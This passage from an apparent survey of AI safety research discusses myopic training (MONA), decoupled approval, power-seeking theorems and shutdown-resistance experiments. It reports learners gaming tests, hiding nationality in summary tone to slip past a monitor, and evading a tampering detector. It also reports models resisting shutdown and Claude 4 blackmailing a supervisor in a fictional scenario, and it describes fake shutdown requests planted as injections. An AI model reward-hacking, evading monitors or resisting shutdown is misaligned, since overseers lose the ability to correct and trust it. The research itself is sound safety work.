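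Suppose the warehouse robot first aims a camera and then has one chance to stack a box. Its second reward is 1 if the camera shows a box on a shelf. It can aim the camera at the shelf where it will work, or at another shelf that is already full. The overseer slightly prefers the first option and doesn't notice that the second would let the robot get the reward without stacking a box.

| First action | Approval for it | Best expected reward at step 2 | Ordinary learner's total | MONA's total for step 1 |
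|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at its own shelf | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Aim at the full shelf | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Both learners receive the same rewards, but only the ordinary learner aims for the full shelf. To get the MONA learner's behavior from a neural network, an engineer splits each episode into single steps before the update, so that the second reward never strengthens the first action.

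The overseer doesn't have to recognize the trick, but she must not favour it by mistake. If she gave the full shelf 0.6 because it makes a clearer picture, both learners would cheat. If someone else had left the camera pointing at the full shelf, even a MONA robot would learn to leave its box on the floor and collect the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a short theorem about what they call control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing, which can in turn affect the agent's objective. An ordinary learner has such incentives over all later states and rewards, while a MONA learner has them only over the current state, reward and approval. The proof follows the arrows in a causal diagram. The diagram describes the training objective rather than the trained network, so the warning from BoMAI's designers about reassuring diagrams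 applies here too.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and his co-authors compared the two kinds of training in three environments. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The main reward for the code was the share of Gemini's tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

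After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. This code passed every test and was eight characters shorter than a call to Python's sorting function, which increased its reward by 0.016. The MONA learner called the sorting function. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

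In the second environment, the same model summarized a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers generated the applications so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time and their nationality every time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

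MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary learner scored well above that and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary learner's score fell sharply and MONA's didn't. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary learner still hid the information, so the monitor was probably not the reason it did so.

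The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of 16 cells in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent can push in both and collect two rewards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these figures from the original researchers' published data for agents trained with PPO:

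| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In all three environments, the MONA agent missed out only on reward that the designers didn't want it to earn. In other tasks, it would also miss good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and his co-authors give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. How much performance is lost depends on the overseer's skill. If approval equals the future reward that an expert could expect after each action, a perfectly optimized MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

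In 2025, Farquhar and his co-authors advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it. That advice may be out of date. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, though the evidence is mixed on whether they do it more often.

### Where the approval comes from

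MONA's protection disappears if the overseer bases approval on results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used its score as approval for the summary. The learner again conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. An overseer who consulted a prediction market could have the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would do well.

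An overseer can avoid this by relying on her own judgement, but then the agent learns from her mistakes. According to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to approve incorrect answers, including incorrect programs. MONA doesn't prevent this, because a persuasive wrong answer takes only one step. In the programming task, for instance, the agent could still have written code that recognized each test and printed the expected output.

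Farquhar and his co-authors reply that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and that designers should make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They also recommend combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate difficult work. This seems reasonable for current agents, but a safe step for a much more capable agent might have to be very short, as they acknowledge, and nobody knows how short.

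Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. His best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. An agent that hardly ever succeeds at anything has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence of safety. One of the overseer's two classifiers had also learned to predict cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize it.

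### Asking about a different action

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the approval it is about to receive. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, had already found a way to remove one form of this incentive. Their program draws two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one, the overseer scores the other, and the update uses only that score.

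Suppose a robot can work, which the overseer scores at 1, or tamper, which she scores at 0. Tampering also adds 10 to whatever score the computer records on that step. If the robot currently does each half the time, the average recorded scores are:

| Action scored | Overseer scores the action taken | Overseer scores a separately drawn action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

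In the first case, training strengthens tampering. In the second, tampering raises both averages equally, so training strengthens work.

Uesato and colleagues proved that with a basic policy-gradient method, the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. The proof covers any policy the method can train, including a neural network, but it doesn't show that training will reach the best policy. For Q-learning, they proved a stronger result about a simpler learner that stores its estimates in a table. The differences between those estimates converge to the differences between the overseer's true scores, provided the program corrects for requesting scores for some actions more often than others.

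The experiments tested both methods with neural networks in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with it by pushing the blocks. Each result below is the average of two training runs, or three for the ordinary learner.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
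| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, penalized by a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by tampering, so its 6 percent rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled policy gradients, whose proof covers networks, matched that rate, while decoupled Q-learning, whose convergence proof requires a table, tampered twice as often. Uesato and his co-authors suggest that the network may have made the correction less effective, though they allow for other explanations. This pattern fits the proofs, but the policy-gradient proof doesn't exactly cover the agents tested, because they used PPO, which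 modifies the basic update.

The agents with myopic approval but no decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Similarly, a MONA robot would exploit a badly aimed camera but wouldn't aim it badly itself. The tampering detector did worst. It had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

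Both proofs assume that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. If it added 10 only to scores for tampering, the averages would be 1 for work and 5 for tampering, and decoupling wouldn't help. An assistant that persuades its user that one particular action is good would break the assumption in this way.

### Short-term training and long-term aims

By definition, BoMAI chooses the action with the highest expected reward for the episode, so its behaviour always matches its objective. A trained network has whatever policy its updates produced, and training on a short-term objective doesn't guarantee that this policy is short-sighted. For example, developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. MONA relies on a similar effect, since it is supposed to produce agents that can carry out long plans.

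The overseer gives the most approval to actions that seem useful in the long run, so a network could score well either by predicting what the overseer will approve or by pursuing long-run results for their own sake. The two policies differ when an action would produce results in a way the overseer doesn't expect. In the camera example, a robot that pursued the highest total reward would lose 0.1 in approval each time it aimed at the full shelf, and training would gradually correct it. But if the robot first encountered a movable camera after training had ended, no update would have discouraged it from cheating.

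*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a related effect, in which agents that learn to reach nearby goals also become better at reaching distant ones. It proves that certain policies generalize this way under some assumptions. The result concerns agents' capabilities rather than their aims, but it means that a short training horizon needn't limit an agent to short tasks.

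Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, partly because a network might learn to do its own optimizing. Farquhar and his co-authors accept that MONA removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning, and that a model with a strong character might still hack its reward over several steps. They argue that a model that finds such a hack by accident is much less dangerous than one trained to find it, because plans that look good but turn out badly are hard to find without searching for them.

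This reply, like Turner's argument that reward only shapes habits, is weaker for a language model, which may be able to search for hacks itself. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* also cites evidence that reward hacking learned in real coding environments can generalize to broader misbehaviour. If so, the single-step hacks that MONA permits might teach a model habits that last longer than one step.

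### The four questions for short-horizon agents

BoMAI's theorem doesn't cover MONA, because a neural network lacks the kind of memory penalty the theorem requires and doesn't choose actions by calculating expected reward. MONA's theorem assumes that nothing after the current step affects the training objective. An engineer can confirm this for the update by reading the code, but must also check that the overseer doesn't base approval on results.

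The benefit of myopic training appeared with exact calculation in a grid world, with PPO and with a language model. It persisted when the size of the grid and the number of boxes needed to block the camera changed, but disappeared when approval was based on results. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so MONA's effect on a language model over a long task remains untested.

Lengthening the horizon a little is sometimes safe. In Camera Dropbox, agents could look several steps ahead without cheating, and further when blocking the camera took more boxes. But a slightly longer horizon can also change behaviour a lot. Farquhar and his co-authors give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent can also find a hack longer than its horizon by accident, if the preparatory steps earn reward on their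 own.

Some of the evidence comes from tests that MONA could easily have failed. In one, the researchers started with a Camera Dropbox agent that always cheated, and MONA training made it stop, so the success can't be due to the agent never having discovered the trick. However, that agent had perfect approval and faced the same kind of camera throughout. The language models also faced the same kinds of task in evaluation as in training. These experiments therefore offer little evidence about whether a network trained with MONA would pursue longer-term aims in an unfamiliar setting.

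## Theorems about shutdown and power-seeking

An agent usually has a reason to care whether someone switches it off later, because it can achieve almost nothing once it is off. This reason mostly disappears if the agent counts only its next reward. Several theorems make this argument for danger precise for idealized agents, and later ones are attempts to replace some of the false assumptions in earlier ones. Researchers have also proposed a safety guarantee that depends on training agents to have no preference about how long they run.

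### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Alex Turner later argued that reward only shapes habits.

Suppose the warehouse robot can either let an operator switch it off or carry on and stay permanently in one of two loading bays. We know how the warehouse works but not the robot's reward function, so we assign three rewards (10, 5 and 2 per step) to the three outcomes in every possible way. Once switched off, the robot stays off and keeps receiving the reward assigned to that state.

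| Reward for being off | Reward in bay A | Reward in bay B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | Bay A |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | Bay B |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | Bay A |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | Bay B |

Carrying on is best in four of the six cases because there are two bays and only one way to be off. With ten bays, it would be best in ten of every eleven cases.

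Turner and colleagues proved a general version for finite Markov decision processes. They considered every possible way of rearranging the rewards of any reward function among the states. If the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time, at least as many of these arrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour staying forever in any one particular state, such as being switched off.

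An agent's power in a state is defined as the average, over many reward functions, of the best value it could achieve from there. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent standing in front of two bays has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

An agent's tendency to avoid shutdown depends on looking ahead. If it counts only its next reward, and each of two actions leads to one new state, the two actions are equally likely to be optimal. Gaining power is also not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

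Here "most" means most arrangements of the rewards, with each arrangement counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions by giving every arrangement an equal chance, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained networks are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure that takes some input, such as a reward function, is retargetable if every input that leads the agent to accept shutdown can be rearranged into one that leads it to carry on. If *n* rearrangements do this for each such input and no two of the results coincide, at least *n* times as many inputs lead to carrying on as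 to shutdown.

In the table, *n* is 2. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for either bay turns the two shutdown rows into the four other rows.

The condition covers perfect maximizers, learners that try each action and settle on the best, and even an agent that picks an outcome at random. The random robot keeps running two-thirds of the time without trying to achieve anything. An agent can therefore have a "tendency to seek power" in this sense without making any effort to gain or keep power.

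The result also depends on what the rearrangement changes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five actions. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards are assigned to final outcomes, most arrangements favour survival, because the player is alive in far more outcomes than it is dead. If rewards are assigned to the first action, four in five arrangements favour a different action, and the player dies. Applying the theorem to a trained network therefore requires knowing which case the network's training resembles.

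Deep Q-learning isn't retargetable away from the first room of this game, because it explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the reward functions Turner and Tadepalli consider. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, because algorithms are useful when they can learn many different tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will tend to produce power-seeking agents, but acknowledge that part of this argument is speculation.

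Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, addressed a different gap, that an agent may learn a goal other than the reward its designers used. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, because both goals fit its training. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of all reward functions that fit an agent's training the training-compatible goal set. These functions can assign any rewards to states the agent never visited during training, so rearranging those rewards still gives a goal that fits.

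They then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it saw in training. If there are *n* states that it could keep revisiting, and the discount factor is high enough, then at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour carrying on.

In their set-up, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, settling in a bay is worth ten times its reward per step, and the robot at the fork carries on in all six rows of the table. But the proof assumes that no reward is negative. If we subtract 12 from each one, the rewards become −2, −7 and −10, and the robot accepts shutdown in all six rows because that ends its losses. Whether AIXI tries to survive also depends on the sign of its rewards.

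This sequence of theorems is an attempt at de-idealization, though each step also added assumptions.

| Result | What it no longer assumes | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | | The agent is optimal |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Optimality | Rearranging the agent's inputs can redirect it from one outcome to another |
| Krakovna and Kramar | That the agent pursues its training reward | The agent learns some goal, and every goal that fits its training is equally likely |

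Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood among the assumptions they would like others to relax. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks it is plainly false of leading AI systems. He gives the example of a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. If the assumption held, the model would be as likely to have a goal that favours stealing the snake as one that favours walking away. Real models have learned what stealing is, and they usually apply that to unfamiliar animals. Brown and Young's experiments on how trained agents generalize also suggest that training doesn't pick goals at random.

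Thorstad is right about this, and the assumption strongly affects the result. With ten states to revisit, equal likelihood gives the agent at least a 91 percent chance of avoiding shutdown. Suppose exactly one goal in eleven favours shutdown, but training makes that goal a hundred times as likely as each of the others. The chance of avoiding shutdown then falls to 9 percent. Training could also have the opposite effect. For example, rewarding a model only for finished tasks might make goals that favour carrying on more likely than the equal-likelihood assumption implies.

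Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations an agent's tendency to seek power doesn't help us predict its choice, because none of its options gives it more power than the others in any sense that would help with most goals. Tarsney expects these theorems to be more predictive if agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

### An agent that can reach its own shutdown button

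In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) started from general conditions on an agent's preferences instead of counting reward functions. He asked whether an agent that meets these conditions would leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it.

Suppose the robot values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, and there is a 50 percent chance that an operator will press the button. Trying to prevent the press lowers that chance to 10 percent, and trying to cause it raises the chance to 90 percent.

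| Action | Chance of shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7 |
| Prevent | 10% | 9.4 |
| Cause | 90% | 4.6 |

The robot prevents. If it valued being off more than staying on, it would try to cause the shutdown instead. Thornley's proof doesn't need numerical values like these. It needs six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
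- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead when it judges an action.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting whatever it prefers.
- It doesn't care about shifts in probability between outcomes that it likes equally.
- It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to influence the button.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers staying on, and to cause shutdown if it prefers being off. An interruptible Q-learner arguably fails the third condition because its estimates leave out what happens when someone overrides it, so the theorem would not apply to it.

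An agent with no preference either way would also escape, but Thornley proved that a useful agent will rarely be in that position. Imagine an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, after either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two runs it either prefers one or is indifferent. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to the short run. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. This means it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run.

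Making an agent sacrifice something it values to influence the shutdown button may not deter it, because a patient agent will accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Thornley gives the example of an agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. If the agent doesn't care about shutdown for its own sake, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Making the agent less patient would reduce how much it will sacrifice, but would also make it less useful.

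Thornley doubts that developers could break the last condition just by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button, although this makes it look like the easiest condition to break. If developers punish an agent for physically blocking the button, it might learn an aversion to blocking but not to persuading, threatening or deceiving the person who wants to press it. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

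### What the shutdown request tells the agent

People worried about existential risk use these theorems to argue that it would be hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when it is about to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad replies that the theorems need further premises to support this claim. He doesn't deny the weaker claim that some agents resist shutdown in some circumstances.

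In Thornley's model, nobody asks the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. Thorstad adds such a request and points out that it gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be very bad. The request may also matter in itself to an agent that respects people's wishes. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat whatever it has found on a walk, but prefers to drop it once he has asked it to.

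In the button example, how a robot responds to a shutdown request depends heavily on what it values. If the request convinces the robot that there is a 5 percent chance of an accident it values at −1,000, staying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so it would rather be off. A robot that values only boxes learns from the request that the operator will probably press the button, but nothing about how many boxes it can stack. If the chance of a press rises from 50 to 90 percent, leaving the button alone is worth 4.6 and preventing the press is still worth 9.4, so the robot gains twice as much by interfering as it did before.

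Thorstad accepts that an agent indifferent to human welfare would behave like the second robot, but says Thornley hasn't shown that future agents will be that indifferent. Thornley argues only that it will be hard to build agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes disobey without being a threat to our lives, and gives his dog as an example.

That seems a fair reading of what the theorem proves, but the engineer still has a problem. To rely on Thorstad's reply, she would have to show that her robot cares enough about people for a request to change its mind. Nobody knows how to show that, which is why Thornley looked for other ways to make agents safe.

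Shared values might not determine whether an AI defers to a human, either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI and a human who have the same payoffs but different private information. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or defer less, even under idealized assumptions.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's own remedy is to train agents that violate the assumption of complete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) recommends training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions until shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST prefers 4 facts to 3 in runs of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. This differs from indifference because adding one fact to either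 run would make an indifferent agent prefer that run, while an agent that satisfies POST would still have no preference.

Suppose a robot can pay the equivalent of one box to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Leave things alone | Pay to delay shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short run | 50% | 10% |
| Boxes in a short run | 5 | 4 |
| Boxes in a long run | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of boxes | 7.5 | 8.5 |

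A robot that maximizes the average number of boxes gives up a box. A robot with POST compares only runs of the same length. Giving up a box leaves it with one fewer whether the run is short or long, so it should refuse. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent with this property pursues its goals as well as it can while ignoring how its actions change the chances of different run lengths.

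Developers can't write preferences into a neural network, so they need a reward function that produces them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues designed one called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). It rewards the agent for doing well, but gives less reward if it keeps choosing runs of the same length.

Suppose an agent plays the same small maze twice and can choose a short or a long game each time. It earns 1 for collecting every coin available in the length it chose, but only 0.9 in the second game if it chose the same length in the first. Choosing the long game both times earns 1.9. An agent that can't remember its first choice does best by picking a length at random each time, with equal probability, which earns 1.95 on average.

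Thornley and colleagues measured agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length. With two possible lengths, it is 1 bit for an even split, about 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. The researchers first trained simple agents with tabular policies, which store separate action probabilities for each state. These agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

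In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with neural networks. On a test set, DReST agents scored higher on usefulness than ordinary agents trained with the same algorithm, by 11 percent with PPO and 18 percent with A2C. The researchers also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which became almost perfectly useful and neutral by these measures.

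They then gave the language models a different kind of problem, in which a model could accept a loss to influence when it would shut down.

| | Qwen before DReST | Qwen after | Llama before DReST | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The first row matters more than the second for an agent that acts many times, although the second looks far more reassuring. A perfectly neutral agent would never give up anything to influence its shutdown, but a model with a 30 percent chance of doing so at each of ten independent opportunities has a 97 percent chance of doing so at least once.

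Another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* covers four language models and makes a more demanding comparison, against models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with DReST. It was 17 to 27 points lower on a follow-up test in which influencing shutdown offered little gain.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that the remedy makes agents worse at their tasks. In one of his examples, a game with two coins lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary learner presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet still scores perfectly on the usefulness measure because it collects as much as it can in a game of either length.

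If the short game yields one coin, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long game offered 100 coins, the agent would average 50.5. With ten possible lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest, it would collect about a tenth of them. Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

How much this matters depends on who should decide when the agent stops. If operators decide, a neutral robot still does all it can in the time they give it, and it passes up only the coins it would have to change their decision to get. The loss is harder to accept when staying on is part of the job. Turner and Tadepalli mention a robotic cartographer that we would want to prevent its own deactivation, and many useful robots have to keep their batteries from running out. A designer would have to distinguish these cases from shutdown by an operator, and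 the reward for run length doesn't do that by itself.

Thorstad adds that developers who overestimate shutdown resistance could accept this drawback needlessly, so it matters how often current systems resist.

### Thirteen language models and a list of problems

In the most comprehensive study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading language models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that the next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

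The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. The researchers had told them to solve the problems but had not yet asked them to allow the shutdown. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Explaining that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's figure to 67 percent, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the figure to 2 percent.

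Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already tested a simpler explanation in 2025, using an earlier release of this work: the models might not have understood what they were supposed to do. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained that allowing shutdown meant carrying on to the next problem. It also disappeared when the researchers said they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

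The models resisted less when they learned that the shutdown was permanent. A model that resisted in order to survive should have resisted more, so this result suggests that the models had mostly been trying to follow an instruction to finish the list.

Unclear instructions to stop can't explain every case of a model resisting shutdown. In a fictional scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues designed in 2025, Claude 4 inferred from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

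### Checking who sent the request

A model may also ignore a shutdown request because it doubts that the request is genuine. Agents that read files and web pages often encounter orders planted there by outsiders, which a good agent should ignore. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tests how models respond to a shutdown request inserted into the record of a task in progress. To account for such doubts, it lets the model ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request came from the trusted operator.

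They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). They tested six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

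Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check and its instructions. In another experiment, they planted fake requests in the data the models were reading, and the right response was to carry on working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped by fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
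| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 looks like one of the more resistant models without the check, but it complied every time on these tasks when the check was included. Its earlier refusals were probably due to caution about the source of the request, since it also ignored nearly all the fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well on compliance partly because it stops when almost anyone asks.

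The signature check doesn't remove all resistance. On SWE-chat, about 61 percent of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. A separate model sorted the reasons models gave for continuing. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was suspicion of the request, at 39 percent, followed by the priority of the task, at 22 percent. On SWE-chat, the priority of the task came first, at 26 percent. Kimi K3 treated a token budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to finish quickly. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, and in about half the failures on SWE-bench the models gave none.

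The remaining resistance somewhat resembles what the theorems describe, because a model with a task to finish sometimes puts the task ahead of the request. But a habit of finishing tasks would produce the same behaviour without any calculation about being shut down. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 to 1.2 percent towards the end of a task, which fits a habit of finishing as well as it fits an agent close to its reward. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked in the middle and then declined.

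The results are evidence against treating trained models as random draws from all the goals that fit their training. If they were random draws, we would expect most of them to avoid shutdown, but all seven complied in the great majority of tests. The results don't contradict Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, because it covers only situations far from anything in training, and these models' training probably included many requests to stop.

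### The four questions for shutdown and power-seeking

Real systems clearly break some assumptions of the power-seeking theorems, such as a finite set of states, but the assumption most worth checking is how much weight each possible goal gets. For Thornley's theorem, an engineer should check whether the agent prefers to stay on and whether it minds interfering with the button. The POST guarantee requires the agent to have no preference between runs of different lengths, and no training method ensures that exactly.

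The tendency to keep options open appears in optimal agents, in several kinds of learner and even in agents that choose at random, but it reverses if the agent's rewards are negative and shutdown ends them, or if training attaches rewards to actions instead of outcomes. The results that count rewards or goals all weight different arrangements equally, so their agreement doesn't support that equal weighting. Thornley's theorem doesn't assume it, so it is a more independent check than another result about arrangements would be.

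A nearly optimal agent can behave differently from an optimal one if shutdown reduces its expected reward only slightly. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory of power to policies that are suboptimal by a limited amount. Nearly neutral agents raise a similar problem. In the example with boxes, delaying shutdown would gain the robot 2 boxes on average, not counting what it gives up to cause the delay. If a nearly neutral robot gives that gain 1 percent of its normal weight, it won't give up a whole box for the delay, but it will give up anything less than 0.02 of one. Slight departures from neutrality may therefore be harmless when an agent must give up a lot to influence shutdown, but dangerous when it must give up almost nothing.

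Most tests on language models measure whether a model obeys a request to stop, but Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent will do and give up to influence whether that request takes effect. Cullen and colleagues' test with costs comes closer to that, although it used small models and the choices had no real consequences. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were much less likely to recognize a test when it was built from real developers' conversations, and Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek still failed some of those tests.
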